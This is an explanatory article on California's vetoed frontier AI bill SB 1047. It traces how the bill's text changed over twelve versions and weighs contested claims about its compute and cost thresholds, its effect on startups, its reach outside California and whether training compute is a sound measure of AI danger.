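# Contested technical claims in the debate over California's SB 1047

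## What SB 1047 proposed and how its text changed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was a bill on the danger that a very large AI model might help someone cause a catastrophe, or cause one by itself. Companies training such models would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, take precautions and keep the means of shutting them down. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it in the last days of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the moment.)

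Wiener outlined the idea in September 2023, a few months before SB 1047, in SB 294. This was an "intent bill", which states what a legislator plans to do and leaves the law itself for later. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and that May hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wiener said he was acting at the state level because there was no federal law on AI safety, and that he had drawn heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI.

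In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that back it from the start. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The committee listed three trade associations as opponents: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. In April, CalChamber (2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the matter.

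Much better-known people later took sides. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, opposed it. Other supporters included Elon Musk, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Other opponents included OpenAI, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Neither party nor expertise reliably predicted a person's position.

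### What a developer would have had to do

The final text required developers of "covered models" to guard against "critical harm". Until 2027, covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

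Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. Much of the scheme depended on this protocol, which had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could request the full one.

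The next set of duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not avoid them by using the model only internally. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

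After releasing a model, a developer would have had to review its safeguards each year, submit a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and, from 2026, undergo an outside audit. It would also have had to report any safety incident, such as theft of the model, to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model. It would have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

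### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on its data, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The smallest computing cluster that met the bill's definition could perform 10^20 operations a second. Running nonstop at that theoretical maximum, which no real cluster manages, it would need about eleven and a half days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced existing models at roughly a tenth of that threshold, so it could describe the bill's targets as models "not yet known to exist".

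*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data. It can require far less data than the original training. The committee compared about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words) for the original training of GPT-4, a leaked figure that it treated with some caution, with the roughly 200,000 tokens at which, according to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to alter a model's behaviour. The ratio is about 65 million to one. The final text set a threshold far above this level. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Lighter modification produced a "covered model derivative", a copy still tied to the original.

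A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid connection, which allows the company to monitor use and cut it off. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and fine-tune the *open-weight model*, and the company cannot recall the copies. In 2024 nearly everybody, including the committee, called this "open source". According to the committee, openness lets independent experts inspect a model, but it also lets anyone alter the model for harmful purposes. Several of the angriest disputes over SB 1047 start from the fact that a stranger can spend very little money to change how an open-weight model behaves, using a machine the developer has no access to.

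### Twelve versions

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) has twelve versions of the bill, from the one Wiener introduced to the one that went to the governor. The dates below match the bill's header, as reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). Those up to July also match the action history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and the veto date matches the status line in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

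| Date (2024) | Stage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction | Developer must decide before training whether it can make a "positive safety determination" |
| 20 March | Senate amendments | Wiener's own changes, ahead of the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 8 April | Senate amendments | Changes from the Judiciary Committee, which had voted 9 to 0 on 2 April |
| 16 April | Senate amendments | An optional "limited duty exemption" replaces the determination |
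| 30 April | Senate amendments | Wiener's own changes, ahead of the Appropriations Committee |
| 16 May | Senate amendments | Changes from the Appropriations Committee; this is the text the Senate voted on |
| 21 May | Senate vote | Passage, 32 to 1 |
| 5 June | Assembly amendments | $100 million cost test added; "reasonable assurance" becomes the standard; shutdown narrowed |
| 20 June | Assembly amendments | Privacy committee's rewrite (hearing 18 June): exemption abolished, "developer" redefined, audits made compulsory from 2028 |
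| 3 July | Assembly amendments | Changes from the Assembly Judiciary Committee; Labor Commissioner gains a role in enforcement |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amendments | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; perjury and the Frontier Model Division go; audits start in 2026 |
| 28 August | Assembly vote | Passage, 48 to 16 |
| 29 August | Senate vote | Passage of the amended bill, 30 to 9 |
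| 3 September | Enrolled text | Final wording, which reached the governor on 9 September |
| 29 September | Veto | Newsom rejects the bill |

The original bill, then titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required a developer to decide before training whether it could declare the model safe. CalChamber described that requirement correctly on 5 April, but the description was out of date eleven days later, when the California Legislature changed "require" to "authorize". A developer could then choose to seek an exemption from most duties or accept those duties.

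By June the privacy committee found even the exemption odd, because it depended on a judgement about a model that did not exist yet. The committee saw little sense in presuming that models above a certain size were risky and then exempting some of them. It also objected that a developer had only to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. It looked the verb up in Merriam-Webster, judged it too weak, and wrote a prohibition instead. Finally, it noticed that the bill mostly exempted derivatives and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer might have avoided the bill's requirements by copying its own model onto different hardware. The rewrite made the developer answerable for both models and derivatives.

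The August changes can be seen by comparing the final text with the official digest of the 3 July text, which Plural Policy reproduces. The July text required developers to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division. The final text removed both the perjury penalty and the division. Developers would instead send a statement to the Attorney General, and the existing Government Operations Agency would update the compute thresholds. Other changes made the bill stricter. The June rewrite was in several respects stricter than the text it replaced, and the August amendments brought the first audits forward by two years, so the bill's history is not simply one of industry steadily weakening it.

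### Dating a claim, and sorting it

SB 1047 went through twelve versions, so a statement about it can be judged fairly only against the version current when the statement was made. One example is the claim that a developer would need to be able to shut down copies of its model on other people's computers. The bill could reasonably be read that way in May, when it defined full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every machine controlled by "a person", which included any individual or company. On 5 June the California Legislature narrowed this to machines held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. The final text limited a developer's shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's own control, so the claim was wrong by September.

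Amendments also have two dates, one for the announcement and one for the printed text. The privacy committee approved its rewrite on 18 June, but the new text is dated 20 June. Accounts of the August changes often give the 15th, four days before the amended bill appeared. Someone speaking between the two dates may be accurately describing the next version, so a mismatch with the text then in print isn't necessarily an error. Old explainers can also mislead later readers, because they stay online after the bill has changed. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes a later note that the limited duty exemption was removed, and argues there that the removal made the bill costlier without making anyone safer.

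Once a claim is dated, it falls into one of four classes. A *misreading* contradicts the bill's text on that date, as the shutdown claim did in September. A *defensible reading* picks a meaning that unclear wording allows, as the shutdown claim did in May. A *forecast about effects*, such as the claim that companies would stop publishing weights, can't be settled by the text. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody saw it in operation, so evidence on the forecasts has to come from elsewhere. A *disagreement about policy* concerns questions such as whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all.

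Statements in the debate tend to mix readings of the bill's text, forecasts and views about policy. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, CalChamber read the bill to mean that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses beyond their control. It predicted that this would impede open release, and argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm. These claims need to be assessed separately.

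Supporters also made both forecasts and claims about the bill's text. The committee's statement that the requirements were "not onerous" was a forecast, but its statement that the bill created no state-sponsored licensing regime can be checked against the text. From 2028, the committee's own rewrite would have barred developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The certificate would not have come from a government office, so the committee's denial was defensible in June, though a critic could reasonably have called the certificate a licence. The denial was better supported from 3 July, when the digest mentioned only an annual audit.

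## Which developers the bill covered, and the claim that it reached startups

Almost every duty in SB 1047 fell on developers of covered models. Whether the bill burdened a startup, a university laboratory or a student therefore depended on the definition of a covered model, which legislators changed substantially on 5 June 2024.

### From "or" to "and"

SB 1047 never relied on training compute alone to decide which models it covered. When Wiener introduced the bill, it covered models that either used more than 10^26 operations in training or performed about as well as a state-of-the-art foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT), as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explained that February. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the March text in much the same way, with performance measured by commonly used benchmarks (standard tests). By 16 April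 the California Legislature had tied the performance criterion to 2024, so that it covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match what 10^26 operations would have produced that year.

The date matters because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less compute. A model as good as the best of 2024 would become cheaper to train every year, while the bill's standard stayed the same. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected that the clause was anti-competitive because a company that matched the big laboratories with a smaller model would still bear the cost of compliance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation*, published in May, replied that the aim was to catch dangerous capabilities, and that 10^26 operations was only the best available approximation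 of them. He thought that the bill would not apply to a small developer "for years", which implies that it eventually might, and he expected the limited duty exemption to spare most developers whose models trailed the leaders. So in the spring it was defensible to warn that the bill would eventually reach startups, but wrong to claim that it already reached them.

On 5 June the California Legislature deleted the performance clause and added a cost threshold. A covered model now had to both exceed 10^26 operations and use compute costing more than $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the June amendments as an attempt to balance regulation against compliance costs, and quotes Wiener on confining the requirements to "well-resourced developers".

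The original definition joined its two tests with "or", so a model was covered if it met either one, while the amended definition used "and" and required both. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Flip" because it reversed how the bill's reach would change over time. The old definition's reach would have grown as technology improved, while the new one's would shrink as compute got cheaper, since $100 million would buy more operations. He hoped that this would matter little in practice, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly faults the bill's opponents, wrongly describes the original definition as resting on compute alone, omitting the clause that gave small companies their best reason to worry.

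Developers had to calculate the cost of training at average market prices for cloud computing, even if they owned their chips or had negotiated a discount. Salaries and data purchases did not count. The $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, and only the legislature could have changed it otherwise. A state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations from 2027.

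### What 10^26 operations cost

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2024. In a real training run it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly two-fifths of its rated maximum. The length of a run that just reaches the threshold is then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That much computing would take 25,000 chips nearly four months and cost about $139 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the cost would be $100 million. Below that price, a model can meet the compute threshold without meeting the cost threshold.

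| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations exceeds the compute threshold by a tenth. If chips rent for $1.25 an hour, however, training costs about $95 million, which is below the $100 million cost threshold, so the model is not covered. At $4 an hour, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs $139 million but uses only half the necessary compute, so that model is not covered either.

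These figures depend on how efficiently the developer uses the chips. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the break-even price rises to $1.80, and at 3 × 10^14 it drops to $1.08. Estimates from the time therefore vary. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) treated $100 million as the approximate cost of 10^26 operations. According to Mowshowitz, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had roughly calculated the cost a few months before the June amendment as $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip. Mowshowitz expected the price to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024. The two tests were nearly equivalent when the legislature combined them, and the cost test was likely to become the harder one to meet.

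### Startups, academics and "budding coders"

Y Combinator, an investor that runs a training programme for new startups, argued in a letter opposing the bill that the term "frontier model" could plausibly apply to Google's search algorithm, and that courts could easily extend the bill to "even pedestrian software". Wiener (2024) quoted and answered the letter on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Y Combinator misread the bill. Its definition of artificial intelligence was certainly broad enough to include a search engine, but to be covered, the software would also have needed 10^26 operations of training at a cost above $100 million.

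Wiener also made a mistake in his reply. He wrote that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model", but it was in the name of the bill's Frontier Model Division, which he mentioned in the same letter. He was right that no duty in the bill depended on the term.

According to Brookings, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs", who would have to predict every possible use of their models. The bill's text at the time dated from 3 July, and the definition of a covered model that the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted from it that month still included both the compute test and the cost test. A student who writes a program on top of somebody else's model does not train a covered model and would have had nothing to predict. Li's claim was therefore wrong as a description of who had duties under the bill. A separate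 worry is that coders depend on the models that large companies publish and would suffer if those companies published fewer. That is a forecast about how large companies would behave, and it can't be refuted by the definition of a covered model.

Brookings puts a sentence from the Chamber of Progress in the same category, which seems less fair. The trade association argued that the requirements "expose new model developers to severe penalties" and demand substantial investment up front. The sentence is misleading if "new model developers" means newcomers, but if it means developers of new models, the sentence is a hostile but accurate description of what companies above the threshold would face.

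An academic laboratory with a $1 million computing grant could buy about 7 × 10^23 operations at $2 a chip-hour, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold.

Nothing in the bill exempted startups or universities by name. The California Legislature's final text defined a developer by the compute and cost of its training, regardless of the company's age, revenue or number of employees. Wiener's statement that "the bill doesn't apply to startups" was therefore a prediction that no startup would spend enough on one model to be covered. The sponsors' FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed*, made the more defensible claim that the requirements applied only to "an extremely small set of AI developers".

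### Money raised and money spent on one model

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), often called a16z, disputed this prediction on 2 August. It argued that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage AI startups. As evidence, it noted that many of them, including several in its own portfolio, had received well over $100 million from investors to fund training.

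That evidence doesn't establish the claim. Investors' money also pays for staff, data, failed experiments, successive models and the computers that serve customers. The bill counted only the compute used to train a single model, and that compute also had to exceed 10^26 operations. The firm's own survey of large models is evidence against the claim. It found three that had probably used more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, and even at $4 it buys 3.6 × 10^25. If startups had routinely spent that much on training a model, several should have been on the list.

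The three models were not covered models either. Andreessen Horowitz had taken 3 × 10^25 operations from the bill's fine-tuning rule, which applied only to anyone who further trained a model that was already covered. The firm correctly identified a narrower error by Wiener, who had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train. The July text set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, an amount that would cost around $42 million at $2 a chip-hour.

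The firm's better argument was that the compute used to train new models was growing so fast that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, which it called a "virtual certainty". It cited a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs. It compared the thresholds with the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by a speed that any modern phone exceeds.

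The comparison would have suited a threshold based on compute alone, but the bill's threshold also included a price, and cheaper chips raise the number of operations that $100 million buys. Moore's law, which Andreessen Horowitz also invoked, would by itself have taken models out of the bill's scope. Higher spending would bring more companies in, and there the firm had a fair point, because the $100 million was to rise only with consumer prices while AI companies' budgets were rising much faster.

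### How far away the threshold was, and who has crossed it

Supporters exaggerated how far existing models were from the threshold. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the gap at tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which makes the threshold five times as large. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, already public when the committee wrote, had used more than 3 × 10^25 according to data that Andreessen Horowitz cited, so the gap was at most about threefold. Wiener said only that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26, which is consistent with these figures.

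With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gap closes in about twenty months and a gap of three and a third in about ten. The gap actually closed in eight. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, in February 2025. Its developer, xAI, which Elon Musk had founded in 2023, had billions of dollars from investors but was still a startup in the ordinary sense of the word. Wiener's assurance that startups were not covered would therefore have been wrong for the first model to pass the compute threshold.

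As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a later xAI model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the H100 figures above, that run would cost nearly $700 million at $2 a chip-hour, and the price would have to fall below 29 cents a chip-hour to bring it under the bill's $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz was right that the leading models would soon cost far more than $100 million to train.

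The number of developers that had passed 10^26 by 2026 is harder to determine. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027, but it counted models rather than developers, and thirty models could come from only a few companies. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, so a list of known runs gives only a minimum. These figures support Andreessen Horowitz's expectation that many more models would qualify, but not its "virtual certainty" about a large number of startups.

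Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. SB 1047 would have let the regulator raise its threshold from January 2027. Andreessen Horowitz incorrectly complained that the bill put no guardrails on this power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the regulator would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards and target the models that posed the greatest risk. The regulator could also have lowered the threshold, but the bill would still not have covered models that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch.

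### Developers outside California

Y Combinator also argued that the bill gave developers a reason to leave California, because companies elsewhere would be free of the burden. Wiener called this false and wrote that the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California", wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the bill contained no such condition and nothing else that tied its requirements to California.

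Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording. The definitions of "covered model", "developer" and "person" in the California Legislature's final text don't mention location or doing business in the state. Y Combinator's claim that companies outside California were free of the bill "as written" was a misreading, because a definition with no geographical limit doesn't exempt a company in Texas. Wiener's phrase was a reasonable account of how the law would probably have worked, but he presented it as though it were in the text.

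Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden commerce between states far more than it would benefit California. It drew a different conclusion from the missing link. Because courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, the firm argued, the bill would not reach conduct elsewhere, and developers could avoid it by moving. That conclusion is too strong, because a state can often set conditions on what people sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a case the firm cited, the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the animals. A laboratory that moved to Austin and went on selling its model to Californians would have been in a similar position to those farmers.

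The harder case is a laboratory that trains a model in another state and has not yet offered it in California. Several of the bill's duties began before training, whereas the pork law applied only to sales. Because the bill was vetoed, it remains unknown whether a court would have enforced those early duties against an out-of-state laboratory.

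## Whether training compute is a sound measure of danger

A threshold that spares small companies is useful only if the models above it are the ones worth worrying about. SB 1047's final definition counted operations and dollars, neither of which measures danger directly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute was the best available way to pick out general-purpose models for closer scrutiny. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, which trains its own language models, and Cohere turned her essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

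### The case for compute, and the objections

A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers call its average error the *loss*. The case for using training compute to measure danger starts from *scaling laws*, which are empirical patterns in how the loss falls as training compute grows. A model with a lower loss usually does better on practical tasks too. Heim and Koessler described a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because no link is exact, they conceded that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

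Hooker replied that better data and methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many weights. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare models by size, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A small model trained on a lot of text can use a lot of compute.

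Her point about *distillation* is harder to answer. A developer can train a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. SB 1047's rules on derivatives applied to copies of a covered model. A student is a new model, so the bill would not have covered it unless its own training passed the thresholds.

Heim and Koessler responded to the general worry about efficiency by arguing that a developer can't evade a threshold simply by using less compute, because with the methods available at any given time, less compute produces a less capable model. On this view, the threshold goes out of date gradually as methods improve, and regulators can revise it.

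The next step in the argument is that dangerous capability comes with general capability, so a model that gets better at chemistry, programming and planning also gets better at their harmful uses. This is plausible for chatbots but much less so for specialised tools. According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools for biology need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker pointed out that one protein model had already exceeded this threshold sixfold without clearly posing a new kind of risk, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that compute thresholds made sense in biology at all. SB 1047 had no separate threshold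 for biology, so specialised biology tools were outside the bill regardless of their capabilities.

Hooker also objected that risk depends on more than the model. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. A modest model can also do much more when a developer connects it to search engines, software tools or other models. Heim and Koessler agreed that many harms, such as discrimination in hiring, come from how people use a system, and wanted separate rules for those harms.

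Compute has a practical advantage over other measures because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Test results don't exist until the model does, and nobody can count a model's users until after its release. This mattered for SB 1047 because several duties, including protecting the model from theft, began before training. Hooker replied that the counting rules were too vague. Some models, for example, contain many "experts" but use only a few for any one input, and existing policies didn't make clear whether to count the training of all of them. Heim and Koessler thought such details unimportant when the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is a good answer for models well above the threshold, but it doesn't much help a company whose model is close to it.

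Finally, few developers can afford so much compute, so the rules fall on companies with the money to follow them. But Heim and Koessler acknowledged that as methods improve, a regulator who wants to keep covering the same capabilities has to lower the threshold, which brings startups and universities under the rules.

### The veto message and the "filter" reply

Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's "most basic functions".

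Newsom was right that the bill's duties depended on the model and not its use, but that was a reasonable choice for the harms the bill addressed. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a general assistant released for writing emails, so a model's intended use is a poor guide to its danger. Rules based on use suit other problems, such as software that decides who gets a loan. Newsom's two complaints also call for different bills, since his objection that smaller models can be dangerous implies covering more models, while his objection about use implies exempting many uses of large ones.

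Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply published soon after the veto, argued that a threshold should be used only to decide which models need testing, and that any restrictions should depend on the results. Without a threshold, it argued, every new model would need expensive tests, which would hurt the startups that critics wanted to protect. Heim and Koessler had likewise called compute an "initial filter".

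SB 1047 mostly fitted this description. It prohibited release only where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But it required security measures, shutdown capability and audits on the basis of size alone, even if a developer's tests found nothing alarming. Heim and Koessler thought developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU AI Act allows for this by letting a company argue that a model above its threshold doesn't pose the risk in question. Legislators had removed SB 1047's closest equivalent, the limited duty exemption, in June.

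The larger problem with the reply is that calling the threshold a filter doesn't make it any less serious to miss a dangerous small model, which was Newsom's worry. It only explains why including a harmless large model does little damage, since the developer just runs some tests that find nothing. To answer Newsom, supporters also need to show that dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer argued this for general-purpose language models, but deliberately left aside what should happen once the capabilities spread to smaller ones.

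The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in June that a compute threshold could miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones. It thought it was possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and "not unthinkable" that a later model trained with 10^25 operations could. It also thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless. It suggested that there might be models a thousand times larger in five years, and that testing every 10^26 model could overwhelm the regulator. Its remedy was the regulator's power to change the compute threshold.

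That power would not have reached a dangerous 10^25 model, because training one costs about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour, far below the separate $100 million cost test. The committee noticed that the legislature might have to revise the cost test, but discussed this only for 10^26 models.

The performance clause that legislators deleted on 5 June would have answered Newsom's objection better, but it was also the clause that most worried small developers. Some critics wanted the definition narrowed to cover fewer startups, while others wanted it widened to cover small dangerous models. Transformer suggested bringing back a test of "similar capabilities", but admitted that it was "a bit of a fudge".

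### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

OpenAI released the first versions of its o1 model on 12 September 2024, seventeen days before the veto. o1 was a *reasoning model*, which worked through a problem at length before answering. It therefore used much more compute at *inference* (when someone runs the finished model), which a threshold based on training compute does not include.

Both papers had considered such techniques and cited the same estimate, that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. Hooker concluded that training compute misses much of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler expected the improvements to help large models too, leaving the ranking mostly unchanged. They thought a model was unlikely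 to "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

Later rankings support Hooker's argument, with some qualifications. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest model, scores 2.09, below the small reasoning models o1-mini (2.16) and o3-mini (2.29). OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of any of these models, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much it differed between them. o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 is about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A single score also hides differences between skills, and this one doesn't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

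The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. Its technical report put V3's training at about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly 4% of the 69 million or so needed to reach SB 1047's compute threshold. The comparison is rough because the chips were a version of the H100 made for export to China. At $2 a chip-hour, the training cost less than $6 million.

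OpenAI's o1 introduced reasoning models, one of the most important advances of the period, four months before DeepSeek's model. Supporters of thresholds can fairly say that DeepSeek was following, and that a rule aimed at the first appearance of a capability is meant to cover the leading developer. But o1 was apparently below the threshold too, since Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 operations to February 2025. Even if SB 1047 had already been in force, it would not have required OpenAI to test o1.

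### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* operations to match what 10^26 achieved at the start. Estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from 3 to 60. Ho and colleagues used their benchmark scale to produce another estimate, which was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

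| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent of 10^26 after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 year 3 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations in about October 2026 would match one trained with 10^26 operations using the methods of September 2024. That would not show that the newer model was dangerous, because no 10^26 model existed in September 2024 and the threshold never corresponded to a known level of danger. Hooker had complained that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 included an explanation for the choice of number.

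Small developers may gain less from this progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured to the move from an older type of network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scales. If this is right, the yearly averages partly reflect the growth of the largest training runs, and someone training a small model can't expect the full benefit. That weakens Newsom's objection somewhat. But the finding relies on extrapolation, and it concerns the main training run, so it provides little evidence about distillation or reasoning models.

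Heim and Koessler also argued that a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves, and might be able to fall more slowly. For instance, if defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws, a capability that was dangerous in 2024 may be less so in 2027. *The Closing Window* considers the point at which efficiency has improved so much that a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and rules based on compute no longer work at all.

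### The thresholds that legislators chose

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that training compute "should not be used alone", while acknowledging that it is easier to measure, and available earlier, than most alternatives. It also warned against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small organisation with an influential model. (The report describes SB 1047 as using only the cost of training, which leaves out the compute test.)

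Wiener's next bill, SB 53, nevertheless kept the figure of 10^26 operations, with no test of training cost, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, have heavier ones. A company whose models are below the threshold is therefore not covered, however high its revenue. A startup with little revenue that trained a very large model would have only the lighter duties.

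| Law | Training compute | Test of money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million |
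| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |

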